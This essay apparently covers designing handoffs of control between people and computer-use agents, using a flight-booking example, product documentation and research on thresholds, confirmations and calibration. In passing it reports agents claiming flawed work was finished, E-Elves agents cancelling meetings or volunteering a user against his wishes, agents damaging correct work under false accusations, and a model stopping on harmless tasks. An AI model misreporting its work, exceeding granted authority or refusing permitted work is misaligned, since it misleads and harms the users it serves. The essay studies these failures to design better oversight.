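# Designing handoffs of control between humans and computer-use agents

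## What it means to hand over control of a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, such as moving a dental appointment or filing an expense claim, and the agent opens the pages, fills in the forms and clicks the buttons. Often a person has to step in because a website requires a password, a step costs money, or the agent gets stuck. A handoff is a transfer of control over the browser or desktop from the agent to the person, or from the person to the agent. Engineers who built remotely operated robots, autopilots and self-driving cars dealt with handoffs long before AI systems operated web browsers, and much of the experimental evidence comes from those fields.

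### How the agent works

The agent runs in a loop, which Microsoft's developer guide describes as screenshot, action, screenshot. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for programmers, describes the steps in more detail. The programmer's software sends the model the user's goal and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing some text. The software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot and the current web address, and the model suggests the next action. The loop ends when the task is complete, an error occurs, or a safety check or the user stops it.

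The model only proposes actions, and ordinary software executes them, so whoever writes that software can hold an action back, ask the user about it first, or switch off the agent's input altogether. The agent also works from screenshots, so it can learn what happened between two of them only from traces visible in the second. This limitation starts to matter when someone else is working on the same page.

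Agents have become very good at the mechanical part of using a computer. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), three models each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They still score lower on longer, messier jobs. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark that gives partial credit for unfinished work, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, which is long enough for the user to have left the computer. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, which includes Yutori's own agent, has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead at 77.9%.

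A person is still needed even when agents score highly on office work. Artificial Analysis gave its agents 17 tools, none of which let them ask anyone a question. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent ended by reporting the work as done and named no shortcoming. An agent that does not notice that it has misread a number will not ask for help, even if it operates the computer well.

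### A cancelled flight

In a hypothetical case, an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight from Lisbon to Copenhagen. On a train to a hotel, the traveller uses a phone to tell an agent to book a flight that lands before noon the next day. The agent, working in a browser on a remote computer, finds one for €180, but the airline's site requires a login. After the login, the site holds the seat for fifteen minutes, but the fare has risen to €265. A cheaper flight lands at two in the afternoon. The final step is a payment page with a stored card and a button that makes the payment.

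Finding flights is an ordinary errand, and OpenAI lists it among the sample tasks in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the help page for its current remote browser agent.

### Control, authority and responsibility

A person or agent has control of the task environment when their clicks and keystrokes take effect there, which anyone can test by trying to move the cursor. Authority is the right to decide whether an action should happen. Responsibility means answering for the result.

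On the payment page, the agent has control, since its next click would buy the ticket. The traveller has the authority, because only the traveller can decide whether landing before noon is worth another €85. If the ticket turns out to be for the wrong day, the charge is still on the traveller's card. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to letting the company's Codex app operate a Mac, advises users to review the agent's actions on websites as if they were taking them themselves, because a site may treat its signed-in clicks as coming from the user's account. This fairly describes how an airline will see the purchase, but it doesn't settle what the agent's maker owes the traveller when the agent gets the date wrong.

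Users can also grant an agent some kinds of authority without granting others. OpenAI warns that permission to visit a site in the cloud browser does not remove the need to approve consequential actions there. Users cannot delegate some kinds of authority at all. Even when Codex has full use of the mouse, OpenAI does not let it log in as an administrator or click through the Mac's security prompts.

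### Five events that people call handoffs

Product pages and research papers use "handoff", "human in the loop" and "giving back control" for at least five different events. Here is what each event looks like in the flight example.

| Event | What the traveller does | Who can act in the browser next | Does control move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Chooses between the dearer flight and the later one | The agent | No |
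| Approval | Answers yes or no to paying €265 | The agent | No |
| Takeover | Opens the live browser and works in it directly | The traveller | Yes |
| Pause | Halts the agent, with the task still open | Depends on where the browser runs | Not by itself |
| Full stop | Ends the task | Depends on where the browser runs | The agent loses it for good |

Only the takeover is strictly a handoff. A question need not even interrupt the work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a Codex user a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer; if no answer comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits when the decision is consequential. When the traveller approves an action, they use their authority to allow it, but the agent keeps control of the mouse throughout and makes the click.

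Pausing an agent takes control from it without necessarily giving control to anyone else. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, were therefore right to separate pausing from takeover, in which the user directly assumes control over the task environment. They examined 22 agent systems and grouped pausing with stopping as "interruption". If the traveller pauses a remote agent from the train, nobody is operating the browser, and the airline's fifteen minutes keep running down. If the agent is on the traveller's own laptop, the traveller can use the mouse during the pause, and the first movement turns the pause into a takeover. OpenWork's *Use desktop apps*, the manual for a small maker's Mac agent, describes a takeover that also begins with a pause. The "Take over" button pauses the agent's input, "Continue" hands control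 back, and "Stop" ends the task.

Unlike a pause, a full stop is not followed by a handback (the return of control from person to agent). Stops can fail, but when one works, the traveller takes over whatever is on the screen, which may be a half-completed booking.

Distinguishing these events is useful because they require very different amounts of effort from the person. Someone can choose between two fares by glancing at a chat message, but someone who takes over a browser partway through a task has to work out which page is open, what the agent has already entered, and what is still missing.

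### Traded, shared and supervisory control

The vocabulary for these arrangements comes from robotics, particularly from Thomas Sheridan, an MIT professor of mechanical engineering who studied remotely operated robots. Under traded control, the person and the machine take turns controlling the task. For example, a driver trades control twice when they let the car steer itself into a parking space and then take the wheel again. Under shared control, both act at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system nudges the steering wheel while the driver is turning it.

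Supervisory control is looser. In the strict sense Sheridan defined in his 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs its own loop of sensing and acting. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, picks the rooms on a phone, looks at the map now and then, and redirects the machine if it has missed a corner. This arrangement tolerates a slow connection, such as patchy reception on a train, because the machine makes the quick corrections itself and a delay holds up only the orders and reports.

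A computer-use agent can go through all of these forms of control in one task. The traveller supervises for most of the flight search, and control becomes traded when they take over at the login page. Control is shared when the agent and user both work on one desktop, which makers seem keen to avoid. OpenAI suggests that people who want to keep browsing while Codex works have it use a different browser. *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (Levytam, 2026) reported in November that Google's new Gemini feature for the Mac works in a background window. If the agent and user do act on the same window, they need a rule for whose input counts or how to combine the two, which is called arbitration.

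The traveller fits Sheridan's definition except that his supervisor receives information continually. The traveller may have been doing something unrelated for half an hour before the phone buzzes with an update.

### The stages of a handoff

Suppose the traveller has to take over the browser to log in. The trigger, the event that calls for a change of control, is the appearance of the login page. The notice is a message on the traveller's phone. During recovery, the traveller opens the browser and works out what is on the screen and why the agent stopped. During human control, the traveller types the password and the security code. At handback, the traveller tells the agent to go on. During resumption, the last stage, the agent takes a fresh screenshot, works out where things now stand and continues the search.

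A person can also start the sequence. If the traveller sees the agent pick the wrong date and takes over, the trigger is the traveller's own judgement, and the notice goes to the agent's software, which has to register that someone else has the mouse. An approval is a shorter version of the sequence. It has a trigger and a notice, and it needs some recovery because the person has to know what a payment is for to make a sensible decision about it. But the person never acts in the browser, so there is no control to hand back.

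### From Operator to the current products

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own remote browser, as a research preview in January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described controls that later products have largely kept. In takeover mode, the user acted directly in the remote browser, and Operator took no screenshots of what the user typed. OpenAI trained the agent to request a takeover at logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors), but the user could take over at any time. The agent was also supposed to ask for confirmation, a form of approval, before submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a watch mode for sensitive sites such as email, in which the agent paused automatically whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

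In Operator's watch mode, the agent works while the person watches. In takeover mode, the person does the work and Operator stops taking screenshots. The two modes are easy to confuse, and Feng and colleagues do so when they describe watch mode as the one in which the screenshots stop.

The system card also explains why the agent asks for confirmation. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday requests and found 13 errors. Eight could be easily reversed within a few minutes. The other five were more serious and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduce the risk by about 90%, though 13 errors are a small sample for such an estimate. On a larger set of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. In the other 8%, a user who relied on being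 asked would have had no sign that a confirmation was missing. For banking transactions, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse rather than rely on user approval or takeover.

Operator became part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and OpenAI has since retired that too. Its current remote agent is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's help page, when the agent reaches a login page that it supports, it pauses and asks the user to sign in. Unlike Operator, it gives the user a secure form for the username and password, after a separate review model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The credentials go straight to the remote browser, where the model can't see them. This is a very narrow takeover, because the traveller's keystrokes take effect only in the login fields of the airline's page. If the agent gets stuck or the user asks for full control, the user can still take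 over the live browser from a phone or a computer.

The agent may not need to stop for the login at all. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT work in the user's regular Chrome browser, on sites where the user has already signed in. The traveller would face one fewer interruption, but the agent would have free use of the traveller's airline account. Avoiding handoffs this way gives the agent more authority in advance, and I doubt many users who install the plugin think of it as that trade-off.

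Anthropic controls Claude's access by application. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer*, Claude always requests permission before it opens a new application, and the user can stop it at any point. Inside an application, there are fewer checks. In its help page for Cowork, the part of the Claude app that does office tasks, Anthropic cautions that computer use clicks and types directly, without the permission checks that apply to other tools. The limits on which applications can open are also incomplete. Clicking a link in an email can open Chrome even if the user never granted access to it, and Anthropic says that it can keep Claude from seeing the window but can't keep the link from opening. Permission by application doesn't suit the flight example, because the dangerous button is inside a browser that the traveller allowed at the start. Anthropic advises against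 using computer use on apps with sensitive financial data.

Google's developer guide leaves much of the design to product developers. Google notes that when a user refuses to confirm an action, the application might send the model a different kind of feedback or end the interaction. One airline assistant could therefore respond to the traveller's "no" at €265 by looking at the later flight, while another built on the same model could end the interaction.

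Microsoft instead designs for a reviewer who may be away from the screen when a question comes up. Its Copilot Studio lets companies build agents for office routines. According to the preview documentation, the agent sends a review request through Outlook with a link to the activity, a deadline and a text box. For a confirmation, the reviewer types Yes or No. The work pauses until someone answers, and stops if the deadline passes first. Microsoft tells reviewers not to put passwords or card numbers in their replies, since company logs may retain them. The email reply therefore can't be used to supply the password for the airline's login page, and someone would have to arrange the sign-in beforehand. Microsoft also warns that the requests depend on the model's probabilistic behaviour, may not appear when a person would want them, and should not serve as a safety fail-safe.

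With OpenAI's cloud browser, the traveller could book the trip to Copenhagen without fully taking over the browser. They would fill in a form to log in, handle the fare by chat message, and approve the payment. They would need to take over only if the agent got stuck, perhaps on a seat map that fails to load. By then, only six of the fifteen minutes might be left, and the traveller would not yet have looked at the page.

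## Deciding when an agent should hand control back

An agent may need a person when it cannot do the next step, does not know what the person wants, is not authorized to take the step, or could cause an irreversible loss by making a mistake. In the booking from Lisbon, this happens when the seat map fails to load, when the agent must choose between the more expensive fare and the later flight, when it reaches the login, and when it is about to pay for a ticket that the airline may not refund.

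The agent's confidence that it will succeed is enough to settle only the seat map case, where an agent that expects to fail should let someone else try. For the fare, the agent needs to estimate what the traveller wants, because it can be 99% sure of its ability to buy the €265 ticket and still have no idea whether the traveller wants it. The password depends on permission, and an agent that could guess it every time should still not enter it. When a loss would be irreversible, the agent has to consider both how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. A 2% chance of buying the wrong ticket therefore calls for different behaviour from a 2% chance of picking the wrong seat, because the wrong ticket is a more serious mistake.

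Some evidence suggests that users judge whether an agent was entitled to act separately from whether it acted correctly. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 university students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. They describe a pattern of "delegation regret", in which students regretted that the agent had gone beyond what they would have authorised, even when it had made no error. The sample was small, but a more accurate agent would not have removed that complaint.

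Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, list eight situations in which an agent should refuse or ask. Most of them fit the four reasons. Missing details, ambiguous actions and conflicting constraints concern the user's wishes, while failed or insufficient tools concern the agent's ability. They also divide their 263 test cases by when the reason to stop appears, which is a more useful distinction. In 166 cases, the agent could see the reason from the instruction or its list of tools. In the other 97, the reason emerged only once the work was under way. In one example, agents told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure cancelled first, then discovered that no suitable seat existed. A check at the start of the task would not have helped, so an agent has to check again before each step that commits the user to something.

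### Horvitz's thresholds for acting and asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out when a program that is unsure what its user wants should act, ask or do nothing. At Microsoft, he was building LookOut, an assistant that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. If that probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

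There are four possible outcomes, because the user either has the goal (G) or does not (¬G), and the program either acts (A) or does not (¬A). Horvitz gives each a utility, a measure of its value to the user between zero and one. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

- Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
- Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

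On a graph with p along the bottom, these are two straight lines that cross at a threshold, p\*. Above it, the program should act. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

p\* = C / (C + B)

Here B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, and C = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the harm of acting when the user doesn't. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%.

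Suppose that buying the traveller's €265 ticket is worth 1 if the traveller wants it and 0 if not. Not buying it is worth 0.9 if they don't want it, and 0.4 if they do and now have to take the later flight. Then C is 0.9 and B is 0.6, so the agent should buy if it is more than 60% sure that the traveller wants the ticket. Few travellers would accept that threshold, because the calculation leaves out the option of asking them.

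Horvitz adds asking as a third line on the graph. Asking is slightly worse than doing the right thing unprompted but usually much better than doing the wrong thing, so its line tends to run above the other two in the middle. The single threshold therefore splits into a lower one between doing nothing and asking, and an upper one between asking and acting. If asking is worth 0.95 when the traveller wants the ticket and 0.85 when they don't, the same algebra gives thresholds of about 8% and 94%, so the agent should ask unless it is nearly certain either way. If the traveller is asleep and being asked lowers both values by another 0.3, the agent should ask only between 58% and 61%. If the reduction is slightly larger, it should not ask at all.

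The thresholds should change with the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that the threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse than usual. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut could do less harm than an agent that spends money. Its worst mistake was opening an unwanted calendar window, and the user still had to save the appointment. The probability in the formula also concerns only the user's goal, so it covers only the second of the four reasons. In the middle zone, the program asks a question and then keeps control. Deciding whether the user should take over also requires estimating how well they will do.

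### A simpler rule for takeovers

Let e be the probability that the agent gets the next step wrong, and L the loss if it does. Let h be the cost of the handoff, including the person's time and the interruption, and q the probability that the person gets the step wrong after taking over. If the agent keeps control, the expected loss is e × L. If it hands over, the expected loss is h + q × L. Handing over is better when e × L is the larger of the two, and dividing by L gives the rule:

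Hand back control when e > h/L + q

Suppose a wrong ticket would cost the traveller $200, an interruption is equivalent to losing $4, and a traveller who has been following the booking makes a mistake 3% of the time. The threshold is 4/200 + 0.03, or 5%. A traveller who opens the browser unprepared after half an hour of other things might make a mistake 15% of the time, which raises the threshold to 17%. An agent with a 10% chance of error should therefore hand over to the first traveller but not to the second. Keeping control has an expected loss of $20, compared with $10 for handing over to the prepared traveller and $34 for handing over to the unprepared one.

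If the possible loss rises to $2,000, the threshold for the prepared traveller falls only from 5% to 3.2%. No loss, however large, can push it below q, the person's own chance of error, because a takeover makes things worse when the person is more likely than the agent to make the mistake. For small losses, the threshold depends mostly on the cost of the interruption. With a loss of $20, the agent should carry on unless its chance of error exceeds 23%.

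The rule assumes that every error is equally harmful, whoever makes it, that the person responds at once, and that someone knows e and q. It also assumes that q is the same for every kind of step, but a traveller who knows which of two fares they prefer may be as stuck as the agent when a seat map is broken. Finally, the rule applies to one step at a time and offers only two options. An agent could instead lower L by finding a refundable fare, which may be better than any handoff.

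Approvals need a different calculation because an error gets through only if the agent makes it and the person misses it. If the person overlooks half of the agent's errors and answering costs $1, an agent with a 10% error rate has an expected loss of $1 + 0.10 × 0.5 × $200, or $11 (ignoring good purchases that the person wrongly refuses). For an unprepared traveller, a takeover costs three times as much.

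The rule does not represent entitlement. Setting L to infinity does not fix this, because the threshold then equals q, and an agent more accurate than its user would still never hand over control. Entitlement has to be a limit on what the agent may do, set before the rule is applied.

### When the person may not answer

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) dropped the assumption that the person responds at once, which had failed in their own office. Their system, Electric Elves (E-Elves), gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent named Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered its user to give talks, and ordered lunch. It reached users through their workstations or handheld devices.

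In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to act and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people sat in the meeting room and heard nothing. The researchers then had Friday act alone if no answer came within five minutes, which caused new failures. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third, applying a rule it had learned, delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

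The researchers concluded that the agent should plan a whole sequence of moves, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, before it asks the human. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent decides alone. A third move, D, changes the arrangements to buy time, for example by postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. A strategy can combine all three, as in HDHA.

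To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to answer at each moment, and how the cost of waiting grows. For a strategy that asks the person and takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is:

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q(person) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q is the quality of a decision, and W is the harm caused by waiting, which rises until a deadline and then stays level. The first term covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the second covers the fallback. From this, Scerri and colleagues derive that an agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. If that harm rises steadily and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute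 as in the last, the agent may do best to wait indefinitely. The researchers also show that gaining extra time is most valuable when the chance of an answer is middling, because the time isn't needed if the person is about to reply and doesn't help if they are unreachable.

In the model, a single handoff can do much worse than no handoff. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking and then acting scored 41.9, and asking and waiting forever scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, the same as acting alone, because an answer was so unlikely to arrive in time. These scores depend on a penalty for waiting that rises exponentially and on parameters the researchers chose themselves.

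The airline holds the traveller's seat for fifteen minutes, so the agent might ask about the higher fare and plan to stop waiting after twelve. In the E-Elves project, people took an estimated five minutes on average to answer a message on a workstation and an hour to answer one on a Palm handheld. If answers arrive at a constant rate, a person with a five-minute average will reply within twelve minutes 91% of the time, and one with an hour's average only 18% of the time. People probably answer messages on phones faster today than they did on Palm handhelds in 2000, but a traveller without a signal can't answer at all.

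What the agent does if nobody answers matters at least as much as the question it asks. If it buys the ticket after twelve minutes without a reply, it treats silence as consent to an €85 increase. A better fallback is something the agent may do without permission, such as releasing the seat and reporting the later flight. Before that, it could look for a fare that the airline will hold overnight, to give the person more time to answer.

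The revised Fridays ran around the clock from June to December 2000 and handled nearly 700 meetings for ten users. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. None of the earlier disasters recurred. The evidence is still weak because the users included the system's own designers and there was no comparison group. In a separate simulation with randomly generated groups of decision-makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases, which suggests that the need for planning was not limited to one office.

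Some users also wanted control that the optimisation did not give them, so the designers let them forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or forbid Friday from acting alone in particular situations. Friday then looked for the best remaining strategy. This is a workable way to handle entitlement, because the user doesn't have to express a prohibition as a very large penalty.

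### Separate thresholds and an attention budget

Whichever estimate an agent uses, a single threshold can make control switch back and forth when the estimate stays close to it. For example, the agent hands over control, the person makes two clicks, and the estimate improves slightly. The agent then takes control back and asks for help again on the next page.

Robotics researchers encountered this problem while teaching robots by demonstration, where a person takes over from time to time to show the robot what to do. The SafeDAgger algorithm predicted how far the robot's next action would differ from the person's and used one threshold for both handing over control and taking it back. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) later used two. The robot hands over when the predicted difference exceeds the higher threshold and resumes only when the difference falls below the lower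 one. The gap keeps control from switching back and forth too often, just as a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 doesn't click on and off all evening. While the person is in control, LazyDAgger doesn't need to predict the difference, because it can compare the person's actual movement with the one the robot would have made.

The advantage depends on how long each switch takes. In the researchers' example, a person who takes control ten times for two actions each makes 20 switches and 20 actions. Someone who takes control twice for ten actions each performs the same 20 actions with four switches. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the total time falls from the equivalent of 120 actions to 40.

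Hoque and colleagues tried this on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold fabric with help from a human supervisor. LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and SafeDAgger in 2. Over all ten trials, control switched 21 times with LazyDAgger and 53 times with SafeDAgger, although the supervisor performed more actions with LazyDAgger (43, compared with 34). SafeDAgger tended to take control back before the supervisor had got the fabric past the difficult part.

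In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues changed the criteria for requesting help, so that the robot asks when a situation is either novel or risky. To measure novelty, they train five versions of the robot's controller on different samples of the demonstrations and check how much the versions disagree. Risk is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will fail to reach its goal from its current state. The two measures detect different problems, since a robot may have seen a ring threaded over a peg many times and still be likely to fail at it. The robot gets control back only when the actions it would take closely match the person's and its risk is below a second, stricter threshold.

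The supervisor sets these thresholds indirectly, by choosing a budget for how often the robot asks for help. If the budget is 1% of time steps, the algorithm places the handover thresholds at the 99th percentile of the novelty and risk values recorded so far. With this budget on the ring task, the robot asked for help because of novelty in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in 0.79%.

The LazyDAgger paper includes no study with a group of users, but the ThriftyDAgger study tested the method as one of four conditions. Ten people supervised three simulated robots. In three of the conditions, they played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. In the fourth, HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously and decided when to step in. The table gives the averages.

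| Method | Who starts the takeover | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Seconds spent operating robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game | 533 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 |

Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with the other two. Some complained that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in nearly identical situations. The study had only ten participants and one simulated task, and one of the developers ran the sessions, so the exact differences deserve little weight. But using two thresholds more than halved the number of takeovers without reducing the work done, and having better reasons to ask for help improved both the robots' work and the person's.

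The double threshold should carry over easily to computer-use agents. If the traveller takes over to fix the seat map, the agent should leave them in control until they have chosen the seat, even if the page starts to look familiar after one click. The agent could also put the fare question and the payment approval in the same message.

The novelty and risk estimates are harder to transfer. ThriftyDAgger learned them from 30 demonstrations of a single task that the robot then repeated, while a computer-use agent may visit a given airline's site only once. Risk here also means only the probability of failure, not how much harm it would do. A payment page that an agent has used successfully a thousand times is neither novel nor risky by this definition, but a wrong payment there would still be expensive. An attention budget has a similar weakness, since a 1% budget would allow less than one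 request on average in a 40-step booking, and the login alone would use that up. Requests the agent must make shouldn't count towards the limit.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough

All of these rules depend on probabilities that agents may estimate badly. A well-calibrated agent succeeds in about 90% of the cases in which it says it is 90% sure. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Overconfidence matters most close to a threshold. With the prepared traveller's 5% threshold, an agent that estimates its chance of error at 3% when the true chance is 10% will keep control, and the expected loss will be double that of handing control back.

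An agent's incentives can make its stated confidence less reliable. In an experiment with mathematics questions, *The Confidence Game* (2026) compares the confidence an agent states when asked directly with the confidence it states in a delegation game. The gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 10 percentage points to 19 in the game. When the agent claimed to be at least 90% sure, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing tasks without help may create similar incentives.

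Warnings may also come too late to be much use, for example after an agent has paid for a traveller's booking. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents' confidence separated runs that would fail from runs that would succeed on long research tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.85 at the end of a run, but no signal scored above 0.60 at the halfway point, largely because the agents kept abandoning one line of search for another. The problem may be less severe for bookings, because they have fewer dead ends and the takeover rule needs only the chance of an error in the next step.

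Estimates for single clicks look more promising. *SafeGround* (2026) presents a method that uses test data to choose a confidence cut-off, with a statistical guarantee on the share of wrong clicks among those it lets through. It can pass doubtful clicks to a stronger model instead of the person. The guarantee depends on new clicks resembling the test clicks. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, found that similar guarantees can become less reliable when the interface changes. They also ranked methods of estimating click uncertainty. The rankings for open models had almost no correlation with those for three companies' closed models (0.08 on average), so a developer who switches models has to test the methods again.

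Training can improve calibration too. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence tend to make agents overconfident, while tools that verify results help keep their confidence in line with their accuracy. It also reports that training agents to express confidence honestly reduces calibration error. But even a perfect estimate of whether a click will land on the "Pay" button doesn't settle whether the agent should click it. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) offers its measure of click confidence as an input to human review and other safeguards, and warns against using it alone to justify deployment.

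The alternative is to base the rule on the type of action instead of on probabilities, so that the agent always stops before a payment or a deletion. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues for classifying actions by reversibility, because otherwise an agent will need no more confidence to click "Confirm Delete" than to click "Next". It also argues that no confidence threshold is sufficient by itself for destructive terminal commands.

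Experiments in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) support such gates. When users falsely accused agents of mistakes, the agents responded by damaging correct work. A gate in the surrounding software blocked every destructive command until the agent cited evidence that the software could check or the user confirmed a second time. This cut the damage by about 72%, even though many agents still accepted the false accusation. A safeguard against poor calibration should work this way, without having to correct the agent's beliefs. However, this gate intercepted named commands, whereas a computer-use agent sends clicks at coordinates, so the software must first recognise which click will spend money.

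Fixed rules can force needless handoffs, and the takeover calculation can estimate what these cost. If an agent gets 1% of purchases wrong, keeping control has an expected loss of $2, while handing every purchase to a prepared traveller costs $10 each time. The rule therefore wastes $8 per purchase, and people who receive many needless requests may stop reading them. Requiring a quick approval instead of a takeover reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it.

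A rule based on action type also can't distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one that uses the same button. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes pairs of tasks that show this. In one pair, the agent books a spa session for a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and whose doctors advise against water above 38 °C. The tub is at 40 °C in one version and 32 °C in the other. A rule that stops the agent before every booking interrupts the harmless one too, while a rule that allows bookings misses the dangerous one. The agent's confidence that it can complete the task wouldn't help either, because both bookings are equally easy to make. Agents that rely on their own caution can also stop unnecessarily. Claude Opus 5 stopped on roughly a quarter to a third of the harmless versions.

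As Horvitz observed, a threshold that someone sets directly, rather than calculating it from probabilities, still implies a judgement about benefits and drawbacks. Always asking before paying makes sense only if wrong payments are bad enough, and common enough, to justify every interruption. Asking is reasonable for a €265 ticket but silly for a €2 bus fare, so it would be better to have the agent ask only above a spending limit.

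In the traveller's case, the software should enforce a stop at the login and at any payment above an agreed amount, however confident the agent is. The agent can use its probability estimates for smaller decisions, such as whether to try the seat map again. If an estimate is wrong there, the traveller loses a few minutes or answers an unnecessary question, but doesn't end up with the wrong ticket.

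## How well agents judge the moment to ask

An agent booking travel may fail to ask when it should and buy a ticket for the wrong day, or it may interrupt the traveller unnecessarily, for example about a cookie banner. To count either kind of error, researchers need to know when the agent should have stopped to ask, but there is no definitive record of those moments. One substitute is to let people step in whenever they like and record when they do.

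### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each do 20 web tasks with CowPilot, an agent that runs as a Chrome extension and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. CowPilot highlights its next click or keystroke on the page, and the person can let it go ahead, pause it or take over, as often as they want. The 400 recordings form a dataset called CowCorpus.

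On the shared tasks, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps. On their own tasks, they took 0.9 of 7. (These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, well short of the 1,476 that the paper counts elsewhere, so the exact share is uncertain.)

People stepped in for three main reasons. The first was to correct a mistake, such as when the agent set a location filter before it had finished the product search, or kept repeating a useless click. The second was that the agent's choice didn't suit them, often because they had never told it what they wanted. Some participants specified a brand of toothpaste only after watching the agent shop for toothpaste. The third was that the agent struggled with part of the page, such as a dropdown menu or a CAPTCHA. Some people who had already seen a task go wrong also stopped the agent before it could do something they couldn't undo.

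The agent's ability and the user's wishes, two of the four reasons from the previous section, account for most of this. Permission rarely comes up, probably because 58% of the tasks people chose were searches for information, which seldom need anyone's approval.

Guo and colleagues also compared how often each participant stepped in, how many steps they took relative to the agent, how late in the task those steps came, and their handback rate. The handback rate is the share of a person's interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action before the task ends. Someone who steps in five times and lets the agent continue after four of them has a rate of 80%. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 20 participants into four styles.

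| Style | How often the person steps in | When | Who has control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | The agent, nearly throughout |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier in the task | Usually the agent |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Sometimes the agent, sometimes the person |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually the person, who finishes the task |

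The researchers set the number of groups at four, so the data do not show that there are exactly four kinds of user. The groups are also small, and the Takeover group contributed only 11 steps at which someone intervened. The handback rate can also understate a person's trust, because anyone who makes the last click of a task scores zero for that intervention, even if they were happy with everything the agent had done until then. But people differ enough that one fixed policy for interruptions would probably annoy some of them.

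### Predicting an intervention

If people step in at predictable moments, an agent could learn to stop at those moments. In Guo and colleagues' prediction task, a model is given the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and decides whether the agent should ask the user or continue. People intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set, a count calculated from the published rates.

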